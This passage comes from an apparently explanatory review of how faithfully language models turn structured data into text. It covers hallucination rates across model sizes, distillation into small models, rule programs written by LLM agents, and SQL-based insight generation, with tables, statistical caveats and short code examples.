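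Three graduate students also compared texts generated by six models with the data. The table shows the share of texts in which they found incorrect or irrelevant facts.

| Model | Restaurants (E2E) | Graphs (DART) | Wikipedia tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 0.2 billion | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| T5, 0.7 billion | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 19% | 25% | 18% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 16% | 22% | 14% |
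| Llama 2, 7 billion | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 12% | 17% | 17% |

The larger model did better in seven of the nine comparisons, but the figures need some caution. Mahapatra and Garain report taking a majority vote on each of 20 texts per model and dataset, which should make every share a multiple of 5 percent. Most are not, so the actual procedure must have differed from the description.

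The two studies probably disagree mainly because BARTScore compares the output with the data, while the November metrics mostly compare it with the reference text. If a larger model imitates the reference texts more closely, including their unsupported content, it will score higher against the reference and possibly lower against the data. The July results fit this explanation, since the larger models also tended to score higher on BLEU and BERTScore, which compare the output with the reference.

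The generated texts also differed, because Mahapatra and Garain used beam search in July and top-p sampling in November. Random sampling may harm small models more, because they often give the right word a lower probability. The researchers also trained all the weights of T5 and BART in July but only a small set of added weights in November. That change cannot explain the reversal for OPT and BLOOM, which they trained the same way both times.

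The human judgements are the most relevant evidence because the raters compared the texts with the data, and their judgements don't depend on wording. They suggest that larger models in a family are somewhat more faithful, and that the gain shrinks when the smaller model is already fairly good.

Both studies also examined what happens when the reference text diverges from the data. In July, Mahapatra and Garain measured divergence by the words the two have in common:

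divergence = 1 − (words in both) / (words in either)

Scores fell as divergence rose, and the smaller T5 model often matched or beat much larger Llama 2 and BLOOM models on the most divergent examples. In November, Mahapatra and Garain used the longest common sequence of words instead and found that the larger model in each family still performed better. Both findings can be true because the first compares models from different families, while the second compares models within a family.

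Neither result shows how noisy training texts affect a model, because both studies sorted the test examples, not the training examples. The measures also count paraphrases as unsupported content. If the data are "Arden wins 16 losses 4" and the reference text is "Arden leads the league", they share only one of their eight distinct words, so the divergence is 0.88, although the text may be correct. In one example from July, the data list a restaurant as family-friendly and the reference text calls it "child-friendly". Mahapatra and Garain credit three models with handling this discrepancy because they wrote "child friendly", and fault the largest Llama 2 model for writing "family friendly", which matches the data.

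### QUINTD-1 with newer models

In August 2026, Song and colleagues reused the QUINTD-1 inputs to test newer models, with 100 test inputs per domain. They prompted GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3, an open model, and also fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on 39,890 WebNLG pairs. They converted the WebNLG graphs to JSON, CSV and Markdown, the formats of the QUINTD-1 inputs. The table shows the average number of errors GPT-5.1 found per text. The last row is for a model trained on another model's texts.

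| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on WebNLG | 0.17 | 0.16 | 5.21 | 1.36 | 0.73 |
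| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on WebNLG | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, distilled | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

GPT-4.1, released in 2025, rarely contradicted the data. Most of its errors were statements that the judge could not check. In phone descriptions, these accounted for 1.04 of the average 1.05 errors per description. The model still made at least one error in 49 percent of its weather forecasts.

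In every domain, among the models trained on WebNLG, the 32-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than the 8-billion one, which made fewer than the 1.7-billion one. The judge compared each text with the data, so closer imitation of a reference text cannot explain this result. The pattern is less regular among the prompted models, where the 8-billion model did slightly better than the largest one on Wikidata and ice hockey.

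Training on WebNLG helped the largest model in four domains but hurt the smallest model in four. The smallest model improved only on Wikidata, where its errors fell from 0.74 to 0.37 per text, and unsupported statements in particular fell from 0.50 to 0.15. WebNLG and Wikidata inputs are both short lists of facts, so the model could apply what it had learned almost directly.

On weather, by contrast, the smallest model's errors rose from 6.10 to 16.66 per text after training. Much of the rise came from longer forecasts, which grew from an average of 126 tokens to 767. Errors per hundred tokens fell from 4.8 to 2.2, and the share of forecasts with at least one error fell only from 99 to 96 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second judge, counted a smaller increase in errors per text, from 7.19 to 10.83. Three of the researchers annotated forecasts for 12 of the inputs and found no increase, with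 3.89 errors per text before training and 3.42 after.

The results therefore don't show that training on WebNLG made the model almost three times as inaccurate about the weather. But a 767-token forecast with 17 errors is useless to a reader, whatever the error rate per token. Much of the problem probably arises because a model trained on WebNLG learns to express every fact it receives, whereas a forecast has to summarise dozens of readings. Phone descriptions also grew, from an average of 122 tokens to 776, and the judge marked far more of them for stylistic faults and repetition.

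Song and colleagues also tested a second model family, Gemma 3. Training on WebNLG nearly doubled the errors of its 1-billion-parameter model on ice hockey, from 2.80 to 5.34. The published results show a larger rise on Wikidata, from 1.71 to 5.49, but the Wikidata breakdown by type of error is identical to the one for weather, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

### Training a small model on a large model's texts

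The model in the last row was trained by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce texts that a large "teacher" model has written, one for each input. Here the inputs were the right kind of data. Song and colleagues used the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning, but with the teacher's texts in place of human-written ones. For most domains, the teacher was Qwen3 32B after training on WebNLG. For phones, they used the same model without that training because it had done better in that domain.

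Song and colleagues had only 100 training inputs per domain and no human-written texts, so they made more inputs by taking parts of each one. An ice hockey record has eight blocks of information, such as the home team and the score, and any selection of them is a valid input. That gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 inputs from one game and 25,500 from 100 games. For weather, there would be too many combinations to manage, so they kept only a few times of day from the forecast. They also made altered versions, for example by exchanging values between two records or changing the numbers in a chart.

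The partial inputs were more useful than additional real ones. The student made 6.78 errors per forecast with 100 complete weather inputs, 2.79 with 500, and 2.01 with the 100 inputs plus parts of them. Song and colleagues suggest that a teacher writes more accurately about simpler inputs, which gives the student cleaner examples. This resembles the effect of cleaning human-written texts, except that the developer changes the input instead of the text.

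According to both judges, the distilled model made fewer errors than the prompted model of the same size in all five domains, but the size of the gain is less certain. Song and colleagues trained several versions and chose one for each domain, mainly by its error count on the test inputs, so the figures in the table make the model look somewhat better than it is. Gemini also counted 4.33 errors per distilled weather forecast, more than twice as many as GPT-5.1. Human annotators, too, found fewer errors in the distilled model's texts than in the prompted small model's in every domain, and fewer than in the large teacher's in three. But each of those averages covers only 12 texts, and the annotators had worked on the project.

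Song and colleagues checked whether the distilled small model made fewer errors by saying less. They had both judges rate coverage for that model, the prompted and WebNLG-trained small models, and the best teacher. Averaged over the domains, the distilled model covered more than the other two small models and nearly as much as the teacher, so its lower error counts don't come from leaving things out.

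For some kinds of data, a student model can match its teacher and still leave out important information. The Qwen3 32B teacher, whose weather forecasts the student learns from, scored only 2.76 out of 5 for coverage on weather, and the judge's instructions describe a score of 3 as "several key omissions".

The student's remaining errors are mostly contradictions. The version that did best overall made 0.05 unsupported statements per text, compared with 0.53 for the prompted small model. But it still averaged 0.90 contradictions per text across the five domains, according to the published table (the paper's discussion gives 1.13). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.14 and the fine-tuned Qwen3 32B averaged 0.41. Most of the student's contradictions were in weather forecasts, which averaged 3.99 each. The version trained only on parts of inputs averaged 1.55 per forecast.

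In one published example of such an error, the distilled model's forecast for Goulding, Florida, gives 7.77 °C with moderate rain for 3 January and 7.46 °C with overcast skies for "the following day". In the data, both readings are for 3 January, one at noon and the other at 6 p.m. The model copied the values correctly but attached one to the wrong day. It had apparently learned the style of a forecast better than how to read the input.

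Distillation is fairly quick once the teacher has written the training texts. Training the student took 1.2 hours on one graphics processor for the longest inputs, and the student then wrote 100 texts in under five minutes. The teacher could take up to 12 hours to write the training texts for one domain. A developer has to repeat this work for every new kind of data.

### Programs that models write

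Language models can now write the kind of rule-based program that people used to write by hand. Once the program is finished, it produces the texts by itself, and the same input always gives the same output. A rule for the league table might look like this:

```python
def describe(team, wins, losses):
    return f"{team} won {wins} of its {wins + losses} matches."
```

The function can still contain a mistake, such as swapping wins and losses, but the mistake would affect every team, and a programmer could find the line that caused it.

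Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, described an early version of this idea. Llama 3 70B processed WebNLG examples one by one and wrote a short Python rule for each combination of properties that existing rules didn't cover. The system ran the code and accepted it if the output differed from the human-written text by no more than about five characters. Otherwise, the model could try twice to correct the code and then start over once. For new combinations of known properties, the finished program divides the triples into groups that it has rules for and writes any remaining triples as plain subject, property and object.

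Noisy reference texts are a problem for this test too, because if a human-written text mentions a fact that is not in the triples, the rule can pass only if its code contains that fact. The system also used training examples generated by Llama, which may contain hallucinations. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that these examples, together with mistakes in the rules, explain why their program hallucinated more than Llama did when prompted directly.

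In December 2025, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, removed the human-written texts altogether. Their method needs only a collection of triples, and divides the work among five agents, most of which are language models with different instructions:

- The test engineer lists all the properties and invents example inputs until at least three tests cover each property.
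- The software architect decides which functions the program needs.
- The software engineer writes the functions one at a time.
- The evaluator runs the program on the tests and asks a language model whether each text expresses all the triples correctly and adds nothing.
- The code analyst studies the failures and either sends particular functions back to the engineer or asks the architect for a new design.

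The cycle ends when the program passes every test or after a set number of rounds, which was ten for GPT-4.1 and 25 for the open models. Lango and Dušek ran the cycle three times for each model and kept the program that passed the most tests. They needed 16 programs to cover WebNLG, one per subject area, averaging 168 lines each. The earlier system needed more than 110,000 rules for the same dataset.

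Specialists compared each system with a prompted Llama model and a fine-tuned BART model. The table shows the share of texts with each kind of problem. Minor hallucinations are slips such as misspelled names.

| System | Texts | Major hallucination | Minor hallucination | Omission | Not fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program by GPT-4.1 agents | 100 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 100 | 5% | 7% | 6% | 22% |
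| BART, fine-tuned | 100 | 40% | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Rules by Llama 3 70B (earlier system) | 75 | 13% | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 75 | 7% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| BART, fine-tuned | 75 | 33% | 20% | 19% | 16% |

The program may sometimes hallucinate, even though none of the 100 texts sampled contained a hallucination. If 3 percent of its texts contained one, a sample of 100 would contain none about 5 percent of the time. An LLM judge that checked the whole WebNLG test set flagged additions in 2.9 percent of the program's texts and 4.4 percent of Llama's. In the sample, the program's advantage over BART is far too large to be chance. Its advantage over Llama is less certain, because a difference of five texts to none would occur about 6 percent of the time between two equally reliable systems.

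The two programs are harder to compare with each other because the samples differed and GPT-4.1 is a stronger model than Llama 3, although major hallucinations fell from 13 percent to zero. When Lango and Dušek used Llama 3.3 to build the programs, the judge flagged more additions and more omissions on WebNLG than when they used GPT-4.1.

The GPT-4.1 program had its clearest advantage over the prompted model, Llama 3.3, on the counterfactual triples from GEM 2024. The judge flagged additions in 20.9 percent of Llama's texts on these triples, compared with 2.7 percent on factual and 1.8 percent on fictional ones. Llama may sometimes have replaced the input with facts it had learned. The program's texts had additions in 6.9 percent of cases on counterfactual triples and 3.4 percent on factual ones. Its general rules contain no stored facts about particular people, so some of the increase for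 both systems may come from the judge, which was also Llama 3.3 and may have been more likely to flag false statements.

The evidence on whether these programs write stiff prose is mixed. On WebNLG, the specialists found fluency problems in slightly fewer of the program's texts than of Llama's, but the judge accepted the grammar of 73 percent of the program's texts and 75 percent of Llama's. On the factual GEM triples, the judge accepted 73 percent of the program's texts and 98 percent of Llama's. Clumsy sentences therefore seem to be a bigger risk on data that differ from what the agents tested.

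The programs also break more easily than a language model does. Some crashed on the GEM data because the dates had a different format, though a crash is easier to notice than an invented fact in a fluent sentence. Neither system can properly handle a property that was absent when the model wrote the rules, but the newer method needs only sample triples to build a program for a new subject.

People can repair a program that makes a mistake. Lango and Dušek gave two programmers 25 outputs, each with one word highlighted, and the programmers took 9.6 seconds on average to find the line of code that produced the word. They also corrected all the omissions that the specialists had found, nearly always within five minutes each. In the earlier study, Warczyński and colleagues had a programmer fix five hallucinations, which took three minutes each on average. The programs also need very little computation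 to run. The newer system generated text for the whole WebNLG test set in seven seconds on a CPU, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a GPU.

WebNLG suits this approach because the text only has to express a few triples. None of these experiments tested the approach on longer reports such as those in RotoWire. A rule can generate the sentence "Arden won 16 matches", but someone still has to decide which comparisons are worth making.

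### Queries that supply the figures

A model can write code to calculate figures from a table or database, then write the text. *An LLM-Based Approach for Insight Generation in Data Analysis* (Pérez et al., 2025) divides this task into three steps. A language model proposes questions about a database, an agent answers them by writing SQL queries, and a third step turns the results into short statements. In human and automatic evaluations, the statements scored higher than those of other methods for insight and about the same for correctness.

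This arrangement allows more varied content than fixed rules, and the model no longer has to do arithmetic on a long table. However, a language model writes the final sentence, so it can still add a coach or misread the result. The query can also be wrong for the question. To find the top two teams in the league table, a model might write:

```sql
SELECT team, wins FROM league ORDER BY wins DESC LIMIT 2;
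```

The query runs without an error and returns Arden with 16 wins and either Brook or Corby with 12. If it returns Brook, the model will probably write that Brook finished second, because the result would not show that Corby has the same record.
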